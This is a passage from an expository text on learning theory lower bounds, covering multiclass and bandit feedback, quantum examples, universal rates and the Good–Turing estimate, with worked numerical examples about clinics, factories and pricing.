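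In general, the 1/ε² term in the upper bound is proportional to the smallest VC dimension obtainable by changing each concept on a bounded number of points. The 1/ε² term in the lower bound is proportional to the largest number of arbitrarily large blocks that the class can label in every combination. Whether these two numbers are equal for every class is an open question.

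## When an example reveals less, or more, than one label

Other things besides noise can change how much an example reveals. There may be thousands of possible labels, the learner may find out only whether its guess was right, or it may have to predict something that depends on the distribution as well as the labels. The hard instances still combine rare points with a random choice, but the proofs have to count something other than the rare points in the sample.

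### Many labels and the DS dimension

When a rule can give each point any of several labels, such as a species or a diagnosis, the obvious way to extend shattering is to pick two labels for each point and require the class to realise every combination of them. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set of points that allows this. The coin-toss proof works unchanged for such a set.

However, the proof doesn't need the hidden labels to be independent. *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026) gives an example with two points and six rules, which label the pair

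(1, 2), (3, 2), (3, 4), (5, 4), (5, 6), (1, 6).

The six rules never produce all four combinations of two labels for each point, so the Natarajan dimension is 1. Yet the label of one point never determines the label of the other. If the first point has label 1, for instance, the second has label 2 or 6. If the target is chosen at random from the six rules, a learner that has seen only one point is wrong about the other with probability 1/2.

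These six labellings form a pseudo-cube, a finite set of labellings in which, for every labelling and every point, some other labelling in the set differs from it only at that point. The Daniely-Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension is the largest number of points on which the class contains a pseudo-cube. With only two labels, a pseudo-cube must contain every labelling, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension.

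The lower bound needs one new step. Keep the anchor point and the rare points with total probability 8ε, and draw the target uniformly from the pseudo-cube. For each rare point missing from the sample, give the learner the labels of all the other points for free. At least two labels are still possible for the missing point, and they are equally likely, so the learner is wrong there with probability at least 1/2. A sample that misses half of the rare points therefore leaves an average error of at least 2ε, and the rest of the 1989 calculation applies. With d now standing for the DS dimension, every learner needs at least

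(d − 1)/(32ε)

examples. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, used the same free information to analyse a learner that sees every label in a set except one.

They also conjectured a matching upper bound. Take any finite set of labellings from the class and count, for each one, the points at which another labelling in the set differs from it and agrees everywhere else. The conjecture was that the average count is at most of the order of the DS dimension. Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022), in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, proved that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite, but their sample size grew like d^1.5. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, proved the conjecture, and it follows that

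9.64 × (d + ln(2/δ))/ε

examples are enough. This has the same form as the bound for two labels, and it is the one-step cost in Li's theorem about sequences of reasoning steps.

The agnostic case involves both dimensions. The natural guess, as *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) recounts, was that the number of examples grows like the DS dimension divided by ε². Up to logarithms, the correct order is instead

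d/ε + (N + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where N is the Natarajan dimension. The 1/ε² term comes from biased coins, and each coin needs a fixed pair of labels that remain possible whatever the other coins show. A pseudo-cube such as the one above doesn't provide such pairs.

A proper learner, which must choose its hypothesis from the class, can need more examples than an improper one. With two labels, it needs more by at most a logarithmic factor, but Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz found a class with many labels for which the gap has no limit. In a factory version, half of v machines are faulty, and every defective product carries a stamp that lists all the faulty machines. If the faulty machines are idle, the inspector sees only sound products. A proper learner must still name v/2 machines as faulty, and it needs on the order of v/ε products to avoid naming too many that are running. An inspector who may predict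 "sound" for every product until a stamp appears needs only (1/ε) ln(1/δ) products, because one stamp identifies all the faulty machines. With infinitely many machines, the class is learnable, but not by any proper learner.

### Hearing only whether a guess was right

A clinic has 1,000 drugs, and each patient responds to exactly one of them. The clinic can try one drug on a patient. If the drug fails, the clinic doesn't find out which of the other 999 would have worked. Learning theorists call this bandit feedback. The learner sees a random point, guesses its label and is told only whether the guess was right.

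The learner can rule out only one label per visit to a rare point, so the difficulty depends on how the number of guesses at each rare point compares with the number of labels possible there. A learner can always guess at random among the K labels and be right about once in K attempts. Each right guess is as good as a labelled example, so K times as many examples are enough. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026) notes that an increase of that order can be necessary, and extends the theory to other questions a learner might ask about a label.

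In *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback*, Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026) showed that the number of examples needed is often much lower. They replace the pseudo-cube with a pseudo-box, a set of labellings in which each point i has a number Nᵢ such that every labelling has at least Nᵢ others in the set that differ from it only at point i. The bandit DS dimension is the largest possible sum of these numbers. Suppose one illness has 1,000 candidate drugs and 99 other illnesses have two each. The sum is 999 + 99 = 1,098, whereas multiplying the number of labels by the Natarajan dimension gives 100,000. The number of examples needed is the bandit DS dimension divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors, provided that some pseudo-box with the largest sum has at least two points.

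Their learner gets close to this number by shortening its list of candidate labels in stages. It first guesses among all K labels and uses its correct guesses to learn a list about half as long that nearly always contains the correct label. It then guesses only from that list to learn a shorter one, and repeats this until one label is left. Learning a shorter list takes more correct guesses, but the learner also guesses correctly more often as the lists shrink, which offsets this.

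*Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2026) proves a lower bound that covers every class. The bound uses an anchored dimension a, the largest sum of the Nᵢ over pseudo-boxes in which at least one point has Nᵢ = 0. That point can be the anchor, because labellings that differ only at some other point agree there. The hard distribution gives the anchor probability 1 − 8ε and each rare point probability 8εNᵢ/a, and the target is a random labelling from the pseudo-box.

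After a/(32ε) examples, the learner has visited rare point i only Nᵢ/4 times on average. Again, give it all the other labels for free. The label at point i is then equally likely to be any of at least Nᵢ + 1 possibilities, and C visits plus a final guess can cover at most C + 1 of them. The final guess is therefore wrong with probability at least

1 − (Nᵢ/4 + 1)/(Nᵢ + 1) = 3Nᵢ/(4(Nᵢ + 1)) ≥ 3/8.

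The average error is at least 3ε and can't exceed 8ε, so the error is above ε with probability at least 2/7. Every learner therefore needs more than a/(32ε) examples when δ ≤ 1/4 and ε ≤ 1/16. This argument works for learners that base each guess on earlier answers, because no strategy can test more than one label per visit.

The anchor matters because some labels are easy to test on common points. The table compares three versions of the clinic with one common and one rare illness, for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. All three have a bandit DS dimension of 999.

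| What the clinic knows in advance | Anchored dimension | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| One drug works for both illnesses | 0 | 949 |
| Either one drug other than drug 2 works for both, or drug 1 works for the common illness and drug 2 for the rare one | 1 | at most 1,298 |
| Drug 1 works for the common illness, and any drug may work for the rare one | 999 | between about 94,900 and 199,800 |

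In the first version, a drug that fails on any patient fails for everyone, so the clinic never has to wait for rare patients, and the number of patients it needs does not depend on ε. In the last version, the clinic can test drugs only on the 1% of patients who have the rare illness.

Hanneke and colleagues had asked whether the confidence requirement adds only a term of order log(1/δ)/ε, as it does with ordinary labels. Zhang and colleagues showed that it can add much more. Suppose the right drug for the rare patients always comes from the same one of g makers, and each maker sells two doses. The right dose depends on whether a patient has an even or odd number of certain genetic markers, but the clinic doesn't know which of g markers count. If maker 7's low dose fails, the clinic learns that this patient needed the high dose if maker 7 is the right one, but it learns nothing about the other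 makers.

Each failure typically halves the number of dosing rules that remain possible for the maker in question. After ℓ failures, a fraction of about 2^(−ℓ) of that maker's rules is left, so to be wrong with probability at most δ the clinic needs about log₂(1/δ) failures for nearly every wrong maker. Zhang and colleagues proved that the number of examples is of order

(g × min(g, ln(1/δ)) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

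The growth stops at g² because g + 1 failures rule out a maker for certain. For g = 100, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.01, this is about 140,000 examples, leaving out constants. Adding the confidence term to the bandit DS dimension would give about 21,000. A single rare illness with 200 possible drugs has the same bandit DS dimension, anchored dimension and number of labels as the class with 100 makers, but learning it at high confidence takes far fewer examples because each failure rules out a drug for certain.

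### Averages that depend on an unknown distribution

The labels in a learner's examples may not reveal the values it has to predict. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, study a task in which each point has a neighbourhood, a set of points that includes the point itself. The learner receives ordinary labelled examples, but for each point it must predict the average label in the neighbourhood, weighted by the unknown distribution. For a given person, for example, it might have to predict the share of people of a similar age who have a high income. The expected squared error must be at most ε.

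Two numbers determine how hard this is. The first, α₁, is the size of the largest shattered set in which no two points are neighbours. If the distribution puts all its probability on such a set, each point's average is its own label, and the 1989 bound applies with α₁ in place of the VC dimension.

The other number, α₂, leads to a lower bound that holds even if the learner knows the target. It is the largest number of points, no two of them neighbours, that each have a neighbour with the opposite label under some concept in the class. Consider a centre with label 0 and K outer points with label 1, and let each outer point's neighbourhood consist of itself and the centre. The average at an outer point x is

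p(x)/(p(x) + p(centre)),

where p is the probability of a point. Knowing all the labels doesn't help the learner estimate this ratio.

In the hard instance, the centre has probability 1/(K + 1), a random half of the K outer points have probability (1 + √ε)/(K + 1), and the other half have probability (1 − √ε)/(K + 1). The average at an outer point is then about 1/2 + √ε/4 or 1/2 − √ε/4, so a learner that can't tell which has a squared error of order ε there. (The full proof adjusts the constants.) The learner can tell only from how often the point appears. As with finding the direction of a coin's bias when the bias is √ε, this takes on the order of 1/ε appearances, so the learner needs on the order of K/ε examples in total. For 100 outer points and ε = 0.01, each point must appear about 100 times, which takes about 10,000 examples.

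In a general neighbourhood system, points may have very different numbers of neighbours with the opposite label. The proof keeps only points for which these numbers are within a factor of two of one another, so the general lower bound is weaker by a factor of log α₂:

(α₁ + α₂/log α₂ + log(1/δ))/ε,

up to a constant. A simple learner comes within logarithmic factors of this bound. If the sample contains neighbours of the test point, it averages their labels, and otherwise it uses the one-inclusion graph algorithm.

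The task is therefore learnable exactly when α₁ and α₂ are both finite, and the VC dimension alone doesn't determine whether it is learnable. If all points are neighbours of each other, there is only one average to estimate, and order 1/ε examples are enough even for the class of all labellings. If the centre has infinitely many outer points, no learner succeeds even when the class contains a single known concept. Some tools explain a complex classifier by describing its behaviour near one point. Bressan and colleagues point out that checking such explanations can take many examples if the regions they describe are small and don't overlap.

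### Several distributions at once

In collaborative learning, the learner must find an accurate rule for each of G data distributions, such as the patients of G hospitals, and can choose which distribution each new example comes from. If one concept is correct for all of them, the learner can use examples from one hospital to learn about the others. For constant ε and δ, it then needs on the order of (d + G) log G examples, compared with Gd if it treats every hospital separately.

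Deng and Qiao (2024), in *Collaborative Learning with Different Labeling Functions*, allow k different concepts, each correct for some of the hospitals, without telling the learner which hospitals go together. They prove that order

kd log(G/k) + G log G

examples are enough. For 100 hospitals, five concepts and d = 100, this is about 2,000 examples if we ignore constants, instead of 10,000.

The lower-bound proof combines k independent hard instances, each with its own concept and its own group of G/k hospitals. It seems clear that evidence about one group can't help with another, but a learner could still divide its effort among the groups unevenly or adaptively. The proof shows that doing so gains nothing by hiding a real problem among invented ones.

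Suppose a learner solves all k groups with M examples on average and fails with probability at most δ ≤ 0.1. Someone with only one real group can invent k − 1 others from the same random family, place the real one at a random position and run the learner on all k. The invented groups require no real examples. The learner can't tell from the data which group is real, so on average only M/k of the examples come from it. Afterward, they can check the learner's answers for the invented groups, whose distributions and concepts they know, and start again if any answer is wrong.

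By symmetry, the probability that only the real group has a wrong answer is at most δ/k. Allowing for the restarts, this procedure solves the real group with at most 10M/(9k) examples on average and fails with probability at most 10δ/(9k). So M is at least 0.9k times the number of examples that a single group needs at that smaller failure probability. The number of examples each group receives takes the place of rare points in this argument, and the total is of order k times the requirement for one group.

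If learning a single shared concept requires on the order of d log G examples, the term kd log(G/k) is necessary too. In 2024, Deng and Qiao left open whether it does, and noted that nobody had proved the logarithm necessary even for a learner that must use the same rule for every distribution.

### Quantum examples

A quantum example is a superposition of all the labelled points, in which the amplitude of each point is the square root of its probability. Measuring it in the usual way gives one ordinary random example, so quantum examples are never worse than classical ones. A learner can also make other measurements, including joint measurements on many copies.

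Srinivasan Arunachalam and Ronald de Wolf proved that quantum examples reduce the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor in the worst case, in both the realizable and agnostic settings. Bab Hadiashar, Nayak and Sinha (2023), in *Optimal lower bounds for Quantum Learning via Information Theory*, gave a simpler proof that bounds the information the examples provide about the target. In the basic construction, an ordinary example shows a rare label with probability 8ε, so it provides at most 8ε bits. A single quantum example can provide on the order of ε log(d/ε) bits, and multiplying this amount by n gives a lower bound that is too small by a logarithmic factor. But all the copies together can't provide more than d bits, so the information per copy must eventually fall as n grows. Bab Hadiashar and colleagues calculate the information in all n copies jointly and find that it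 stays small compared with d unless n is at least of order d/ε.

The lower bound for proper learners is less robust. Its simplest version uses the example of the factory with one idle machine, where a proper learner must name the idle machine but sees products only from the others. In the quantum coupon-collector problem, the learner receives copies of the uniform superposition over an unknown set of k items and must identify the set.

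Take 50 machines, 49 of them running. Each copy has amplitude 1/7 on every running machine and 0 on the idle one. The learner can test whether the copy equals the uniform superposition over all 50 machines, which has amplitude 1/√50 everywhere. The answer is "yes" with probability equal to the square of the overlap,

(49 × 1/7 × 1/√50)² = 0.98.

After a "no", only the part of the copy that differs from the uniform superposition remains, and this part lies almost entirely on the idle machine. Measuring it identifies the idle machine with probability 0.98. The learner needs about 50 copies to get a "no", whereas a learner with ordinary random draws needs about 219 on average to see every running machine. With a million machines, these numbers rise to about one million copies and 14.4 million draws.

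In the classical proof, the omitted machine is equally likely to be any machine that hasn't appeared in the sample, because each draw only shows one running machine. A quantum copy depends on all the running machines at once, so the learner can detect which machine is missing without first eliminating the others. The step that treats all unseen machines as indistinguishable therefore fails, and the coupon-collector logarithm disappears.

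The advantage shrinks as more items are missing. If m items are missing, *Quantum Coupon Collector* shows that the learner needs on the order of

k log min(k, m + 1)

copies. Once m is comparable to k, the superposition is far from uniform over all the items, the test no longer isolates the gap, and the classical k log k returns. *Nearly Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Fourier-Sparse Boolean Functions* (2026) uses this bound to show that learning functions with at most k terms in their Fourier expansion takes order k log k uniform quantum examples, for k well below the size of the domain. The lower bound allows any joint measurement of the copies.

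Nayak and Sinha (2024), in *Proper versus Improper Quantum PAC Learning*, restored the gap between proper and improper learners by attaching to each item an unknown code, chosen at random from a very large set. An ordinary sample is as useful as before, since the codes carry no information about which items are missing. But a quantum learner that doesn't know the codes can't prepare the uniform superposition that the test needs, and if it discards the codes, each copy becomes an ordinary random draw. For the resulting classes with d ≥ 5, proper learners need on the order of (d/ε) log(1/ε) quantum examples, while improper ones need order d/ε for constant δ. Nayak and Sinha argue that such codes are less artificial than they look, because real records usually contain details irrelevant to the question, such as eye colour in a survey of heights.

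## One hard distribution for every sample size

The hard distributions in the preceding proofs depend on ε, and therefore on the number of examples. A larger sample requires a new distribution with rarer points. In practice, the source of the data usually stays the same while examples accumulate. Antos and Lugosi raised this objection in 1997, pointing out that a lower bound of order d/n at every n still allows the error to fall exponentially for every fixed target and distribution.

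The clinic's error falls exponentially with the number of patients n. Each of its 100 rare illnesses affects 0.08% of patients, and the best possible error, averaged over random response patterns, is 0.04 × (1 − 0.0008)ⁿ. With 1,000 patients this is 1.8%, about the same as the general lower bound on expected error for d = 101. With 10,000 patients it is 0.0013%, while the general bound is still 0.18%. The bound at that sample size comes from a different clinic, where each rare illness affects one patient in 10,000.

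The same happens in any class with finitely many concepts. A concept with error e fits n examples with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so the chance that any concept with positive error fits them all falls exponentially in n, at a rate set by the smallest positive error. It also happens when the distribution has finitely many points, because a learner can memorise their labels. A fixed distribution can therefore stay hard only if it puts probability on infinitely many points.

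### Rates that hold for each distribution

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, developed a theory of learning for fixed distributions. A class is universally learnable at rate R if there is a learner such that

for every realizable P there exist C, c > 0 with E[error] ≤ C × R(cn) for all n.

The PAC model has the same form, except that C and c must be the same for all distributions. Here a distribution also counts as realizable if concepts in the class can come arbitrarily close to zero error, even if none reaches it. A matching lower bound must show that for every learner, there is a single distribution on which its error is at least C × R(cn) for infinitely many n. Statisticians call this a strong minimax lower bound.

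Bousquet and colleagues proved that, for every class with at least three concepts, the best possible rate is e⁻ⁿ, 1/n or arbitrarily slow. "Arbitrarily slow" means that some learner's error tends to zero on each distribution, but no rate R, however slow, holds for every distribution.

Two kinds of infinite tree determine which rate applies. A Littlestone tree is a binary tree with a point at each node and a branch for each of the point's two labels. For every finite path, some concept must fit all the labels along it. Thresholds on the real line have an infinite Littlestone tree, with 1/2 at the root, 1/4 and 3/4 at the next level, and so on, halving the interval forever. Thresholds on the whole numbers have no infinite Littlestone tree, because once some number has the label 1, only finitely many thresholds remain, and the branches below that label must end.

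A class without an infinite Littlestone tree has rate e⁻ⁿ. Some learner for the class predicts labels one at a time and makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence that fits the class, although nobody can bound the number in advance. On random data from a fixed distribution, this learner has probably made its last mistake after some number b of examples. Bousquet and colleagues run it on many separate batches of size b and take a vote over the resulting predictions, so the chance of an error falls exponentially in n/b. The size b depends on the distribution, so the learner has to estimate it from the data.

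The other kind, a VC-Littlestone (VCL) tree, has one point at its root, sets of two points at the next level, then sets of three, and so on, with a branch for every labelling of each set. A class with an infinite VCL tree has arbitrarily slow rates, and a class with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree has rate 1/n.

These rates have little to do with the VC dimension. Suppose a company has infinitely many sites, site i has i machines, and all the faulty machines are at one site, where any subset of the machines may be faulty. The set of possible fault patterns has infinite VC dimension, so no PAC learner exists. But if an inspector blames a machine only after seeing it produce a defect, the inspector's error falls exponentially with the sample size on every distribution, because only finitely many machines are faulty.

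Knowing that the error falls exponentially does not tell us when the fall begins. The clinic's error halves with every 870 or so additional patients. If the same 8% of patients were spread over 10,000 rare illnesses instead, halving the error would take about 87,000 more patients. The PAC bound is still the relevant guarantee for someone who has a fixed sample and doesn't know the distribution.

### Fixing one target for infinitely many sample sizes

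For a class with an infinite Littlestone tree, the proof that no learner can achieve a rate faster than 1/n uses one random path down the tree to choose both the labels and the distribution. At each node, a fair coin toss chooses a label, and the path follows the branch with that label. The path visits infinitely many points x₁, x₂, x₃, …. The target gives these points the labels that the coin tosses chose, and the distribution gives xₖ probability 2⁻ᵏ.

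In the threshold example, the label of xₖ determines which side of xₖ all later points on the path lie on, so seeing any of them reveals that label. The label therefore remains a fair coin toss for the learner only if the whole sample comes from x₁ to xₖ₋₁. With n = 2ᵏ examples, this happens with probability (1 − 2/n)ⁿ, which is at least 0.1 for n ≥ 8. Since xₖ has probability 1/n, the average error over paths is at least 1/(20n).

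This average yields a hard path for each n, but the theorem needs one path that is hard for infinitely many n. Call level k bad for a path if the learner mislabels xₖ with probability at least 1/4, given a sample that stays above xₖ. Over random paths this probability averages at least 1/2, and it cannot exceed 1, so level k is bad for at least a third of the paths. So for every K, at least a third of the paths have a bad level beyond K. These sets of paths shrink as K grows but never below a third, so at least a third of the paths have infinitely many bad levels. On each of these paths, the error is at least 1/(40n) for infinitely many n.

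This step works because the probability of a mistake is at most 1, much as the 1989 proof relied on the error being at most 8ε. Without such a bound, a different tiny group of targets could account for the whole average at each n, and each individual target might be hard for only finitely many n. Antos and Lugosi had proved a general version with Fatou's lemma, a standard result about limits of averages. Their version requires a random target whose distribution does not depend on n and whose largest error stays within a constant factor of its average error for infinitely many n.

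They used it to obtain strong bounds that grow with the complexity of the class. Suppose that each of k plant species germinates only below some unknown temperature, and that every trial picks a species and a temperature uniformly at random. After n trials, the gap between the highest temperature at which a species germinated and the lowest at which it failed covers about 2k/n of the range on average. The best guess is the middle of the gap, which is off by a quarter of its width on average. The error is therefore about

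k/(2n),

and Antos and Lugosi proved that, for every learner, some fixed set of thresholds keeps the error above any smaller multiple of k/n for infinitely many n. The distribution is uniform throughout, so the learner may know it.

The argument carries over to any class that contains k such independent thresholds, where k is v for half-spaces in v dimensions and 2v for boxes. The VC dimension d of boxes is also 2v, so their bound is within a factor of two of d/n, the guarantee that holds for every distribution. The objection therefore changes little for many geometric classes, because on some fixed distribution the error keeps returning to about half of the worst-case guarantee.

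### Infinitely many blocks of machines

In the factory example, consistent learners needed an extra factor of log(1/ε) examples because the last machine takes so long to appear. That argument also used a distribution chosen for a particular ε. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) shows that, for some classes, the logarithmic factor remains even when the distribution stays fixed as ε shrinks.

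Give the factory infinitely many machines, at most one of which is faulty, and arrange them in blocks. Block t has 2ᵗ machines and makes a share 2⁻ᵗ of the output, so each of its machines makes 4⁻ᵗ. In fact no machine is faulty. The coupon-collector argument shows that, for t ≥ 6, a sample of

n = ½ × 4ᵗ × ln(2ᵗ)

products misses some machine in block t with probability at least 1/2. The careless inspector blames that machine and has error 4⁻ᵗ. The expected error is at least half of this, which works out to at least

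ln(n)/(9n).

The same distribution gives this result at a different sample size for each t. For t = 10, the block has 1,024 machines and the sample size is about 3.6 million. On average, 32 of the machines are missing from the sample, so the inspector is almost certain to fail. At larger n, once the inspector has seen every machine in block 10, the unseen machines in block 11 cause the failure.

The faulty machine's share of the output can no longer shrink as n grows, so the expected error of the careful inspector, who waits for a defect, falls exponentially. The careless inspector's expected error can fall no faster than ln(n)/n, so the two now differ by much more than a logarithmic factor.

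### What the class must contain

For single-point rules, products from other blocks don't matter, because each sound product clears only its own machine. In a general class, a concept that singles out one point of block t may also disagree with the target on later blocks, so a sample point from a later block could rule it out. Hanneke and Xu therefore require the sample to miss all later blocks. They calculate the total probability of those blocks as 2 to the power −kₜ, where kₜ is the size of block t, but with the weights they chose it is 2⁻ᵗ, which is far too large. The proof works if the weights fall fast enough that all blocks after t together have probability at most 1/n, where n is the sample size used for block t. The sample then misses them with probability at least about 1/e.

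The class must then have what Hanneke and Xu call an infinite star-eluder sequence, which is an infinite list of points divided into blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each point in a block, some concept in the class disagrees with the target at that point but agrees with it on the rest of the block and on all earlier blocks.

An infinite star number does not guarantee one distribution that is hard at every sample size. Suppose that whenever there are faults, the faulty machines are exactly one machine in some block t and every machine in the earlier blocks. Each block is then a star around the rule "no machine is faulty", so the star number is infinite. But one sound product from block 3 rules out faults in all later blocks, leaving only finitely many rules. For this class, every consistent learner has error of order 1/n on each fixed distribution.

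Hanneke and Xu found four possible rates for the worst consistent learner. The rate is e⁻ⁿ for finite classes and arbitrarily slow for classes of infinite VC dimension. For all other classes, it is 1/n or log(n)/n, depending on the class's star-eluder sequences. The table compares these rates with the best learner's.

| Class | Best PAC rate | Best learner, fixed distribution | Worst consistent learner, fixed distribution |
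|---|---|---|---|
| Any finite class of three or more concepts | 1/n | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ |
| Thresholds on whole numbers | 1/n | e⁻ⁿ | 1/n |
| Single-point rules on whole numbers | 1/n | e⁻ⁿ | log(n)/n |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
| Half-planes | 1/n | 1/n | log(n)/n |
| Faults confined to one site | none | e⁻ⁿ | arbitrarily slow |
| All labellings of the whole numbers | none | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

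The sixth row has the widest gap. Suppose no machine is faulty, and one site makes a fraction p of all products, split equally among at least 4np machines. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1/2, a sample of n products contains at most 2np from this site, so at least half of the site's machines are missing from the sample. An inspector who declares all the missing machines faulty fits the data but has error at least p/2. Since sites can be as large as we like, p can fall as slowly as we like as n grows.

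### The noisy case

Noise changes the possible rates. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) determined the best rates for excess error when no concept has to fit the labels. Finite classes still have rate e⁻ⁿ. Infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree can achieve rates arbitrarily close to e⁻ⁿ, but not e⁻ⁿ itself. Classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree have rate o(n^(−1/2)). Their excess error times √n tends to zero on every distribution, but no single faster rate holds for all distributions. Classes with an infinite VCL tree have arbitrarily slow rates.

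A rough calculation shows where o(n^(−1/2)) comes from. Take a point of probability p whose label has bias γ. Getting its sign wrong adds 2γp to the excess error, and learning the sign takes about 1/(pγ²) examples. At that sample size the excess error is about 2√(p/n). A PAC lower bound can keep p constant and shrink γ as n grows, which gives 1/√n. A fixed distribution must contain infinitely many such points to stay hard, so their probabilities tend to zero and the excess error falls slightly faster than 1/√n. Making γ tiny delays learning each point's sign until n is enormous, so the improvement over 1/√n can be as slight as one likes. Without noise, a point of probability p adds p to the error and takes about 1/p examples to find, so the error is about 1/n whatever p is, and fixing the distribution doesn't weaken the bound.

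Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found only three rates for the learner that outputs the concept with the fewest training errors: e⁻ⁿ for finite classes, o(n^(−1/2)) for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slow for classes of infinite VC dimension. With noise, the classification no longer separates 1/n from log(n)/n, so half-planes and thresholds on whole numbers fall in the same category.

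### Setting a price from past buyers

The same questions arise outside classification. A seller has one item and one buyer, whose valuation comes from an unknown distribution. At price p, the expected revenue is p times the probability that the valuation is at least p. The seller sees n past valuations and wants to choose a price whose expected revenue is close to the best possible.

A standard PAC lower bound compares a distribution in which every buyer values the item at 1 with one in which a fraction 1/n² of buyers value it at n³ and the rest value it at 1. The best revenue is 1 in the first case and n in the second, but n samples almost certainly contain only 1s. Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* that each of these distributions has at most two values and is easy to learn if it stays fixed. The difficulty comes entirely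 from making the high-value buyers rarer and their value higher as n grows.

They explain that theorists have well-understood tools, such as Fano's inequality, for building a separate hard distribution for each n, but that building one distribution that stays hard for infinitely many n takes new ideas. For bounded valuations, they use an infinite binary tree whose nodes are values between 1/2 and 1, and a random path through it determines the distribution. At each node, a coin toss decides which side the best price lies on. The probabilities are chosen so that a sample of the matching size probably contains only values from the path so far, which give too little information about its next turn. A seller who comes close enough to the best revenue has in effect guessed that turn. Fatou's lemma then shows that there is a single path on which the seller fails infinitely often.

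The resulting rates resemble those for noisy classification:

| Distribution of valuations | Rate at which the revenue gap can close |
|---|---|
| Finitely many values | e⁻ⁿ |
| Separated values, such as whole numbers, with a best price | as close to e⁻ⁿ as one likes |
| Bounded values | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Any values, with a best price | as close to 1/√n as one likes |
| Finite best revenue that no price attains | arbitrarily slow |

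Choosing the price with the highest revenue on the sample can fail in the second row. Suppose a buyer values the item at 4ᵏ with probability (3/8)/4ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and otherwise at 1. A price of 1 earns 1 per buyer on average, and every higher price earns at most 1/2. But a sample of 4ᵏ buyers has about a 5% chance of containing at least two who value the item at 4ᵏ. The price 4ᵏ then earns at least 2 per buyer on the sample, so the seller picks a bad price. The chance of this stays about 5% at sample sizes 4, 16, 64 and so on, so the average loss never tends to zero. Hanneke and colleagues avoid this with a rule that prefers low prices unless a higher one is clearly better, and that relaxes this preference as data accumulate.

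### Matching the best learner on every distribution

Universal rates do not fix the constants C and c, so two learners with the same rate can have very different errors on a particular distribution. A stronger reply to the worst-case bounds would be a learner that does nearly as well on every distribution as the best learner designed for that distribution. Darnstädt and Simon proposed this goal in 2011 under the name "smart" learning. Such a learner would let people with easy data benefit without knowing in advance that their data are easy.

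The goal is impossible in general. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi found a class and a family of distributions for which the error of learners that know the distribution quickly tends to zero. But for any learner that doesn't know the distribution, and any sample size, the family contains a distribution on which the learner does barely better than guessing. The example with one fair bit among N bits is similar.

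*Relatively Smart* attributes this failure to distributions that are hard to tell apart. Suppose the domain has a million points, and every concept gives the same label to all but at most 1,000 of them. Under the uniform distribution, a learner that sees one labelled example and predicts that label everywhere has an expected error of about 0.2%. Under a distribution concentrated on the 1,000 exceptions and a few other points, the same learner can do very badly. Unlabelled data can reveal such a distribution, because its samples contain more repeats than uniform samples would, but ruling out all the harmful distributions takes on the order of 1,000 examples. With fewer, the learner can't verify that its error is small, even when its data is uniform.

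The paper therefore sets a weaker target. A certificate is an estimate, computed from unlabelled examples alone, that on average is at least as large as the learner's true error under every allowed distribution, even those the learner was not designed for. The new learner has to compete only with errors that can be certified in this way. With on the order of m² examples, the one-inclusion graph algorithm achieves an error within a constant factor, plus an arbitrarily small error term, of the lowest error that m examples can certify. The paper also proves that any learner with this guarantee needs a number of examples nearly quadratic in m.

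Restricting the allowed distributions can make the certifiable errors harder for a learner to match. A certificate then has to hold for fewer distributions, so smaller errors become certifiable. For some families of distributions, no learner can match the certifiable errors, however many additional examples it receives.

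## What unseen and once-seen examples imply for memorisation and factual errors

In many of these proofs, a learner's error comes from the missing mass, the total probability of the points that the sample doesn't contain. Counting the examples that appear exactly once gives a good estimate of it. The same count helps to explain why accurate learners memorise rare examples and why language models state false facts.

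### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a biologist catches 20 fish: nine carp, six perch, two pike, and one each of trout, eel and bream. The biologist can estimate the chance that the next fish belongs to a new species by taking the fraction of the catch whose species appeared only once, which is 3/20, or 15%. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

It works because of a symmetry. Pick one of the n draws at random. It is the only one of its kind exactly when its kind is missing from the other n − 1 draws. The expected share of once-seen draws is therefore the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws, which is the sum over all x of

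p(x)(1 − p(x))ⁿ⁻¹.

The expected missing mass after n draws is the same sum with exponent n instead of n − 1. The two sums differ by the sum of p(x) × p(x)(1 − p(x))ⁿ⁻¹. Since p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ is at most 1/n and the probabilities add up to 1, the difference is at most 1/n for any distribution.

In a sample of 1,000 patients from the clinic with 100 rare illnesses, about 36 of the illnesses appear exactly once, so the estimated total probability of the unseen illnesses is 3.6%. About 45 illnesses don't appear at all, and since each affects 0.08% of patients, their actual total probability is also about 3.6%. The clinic can make this estimate without knowing how many illnesses exist or how common they are, but the estimate doesn't identify the missing ones.

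Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restate a guarantee by David McAllester and Luis Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate differs from the true missing mass by at most

1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/δ)/n).

For δ = 0.01, this is about 5.9 percentage points with 10,000 draws and 0.6 points with a million, but it gives no guarantee for a sample of 20 fish.

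A similar calculation shows that the kinds seen once have a total probability of about 2/n times the number of kinds seen twice. Only the pike appeared twice, so trout, eel and bream together make up about 10% of the pond, an average of 3.3% each. That is less than each one's 5% share of the catch, because a rare species that turns up in a small sample is usually overrepresented by chance.

### The cost of ignoring an example seen once

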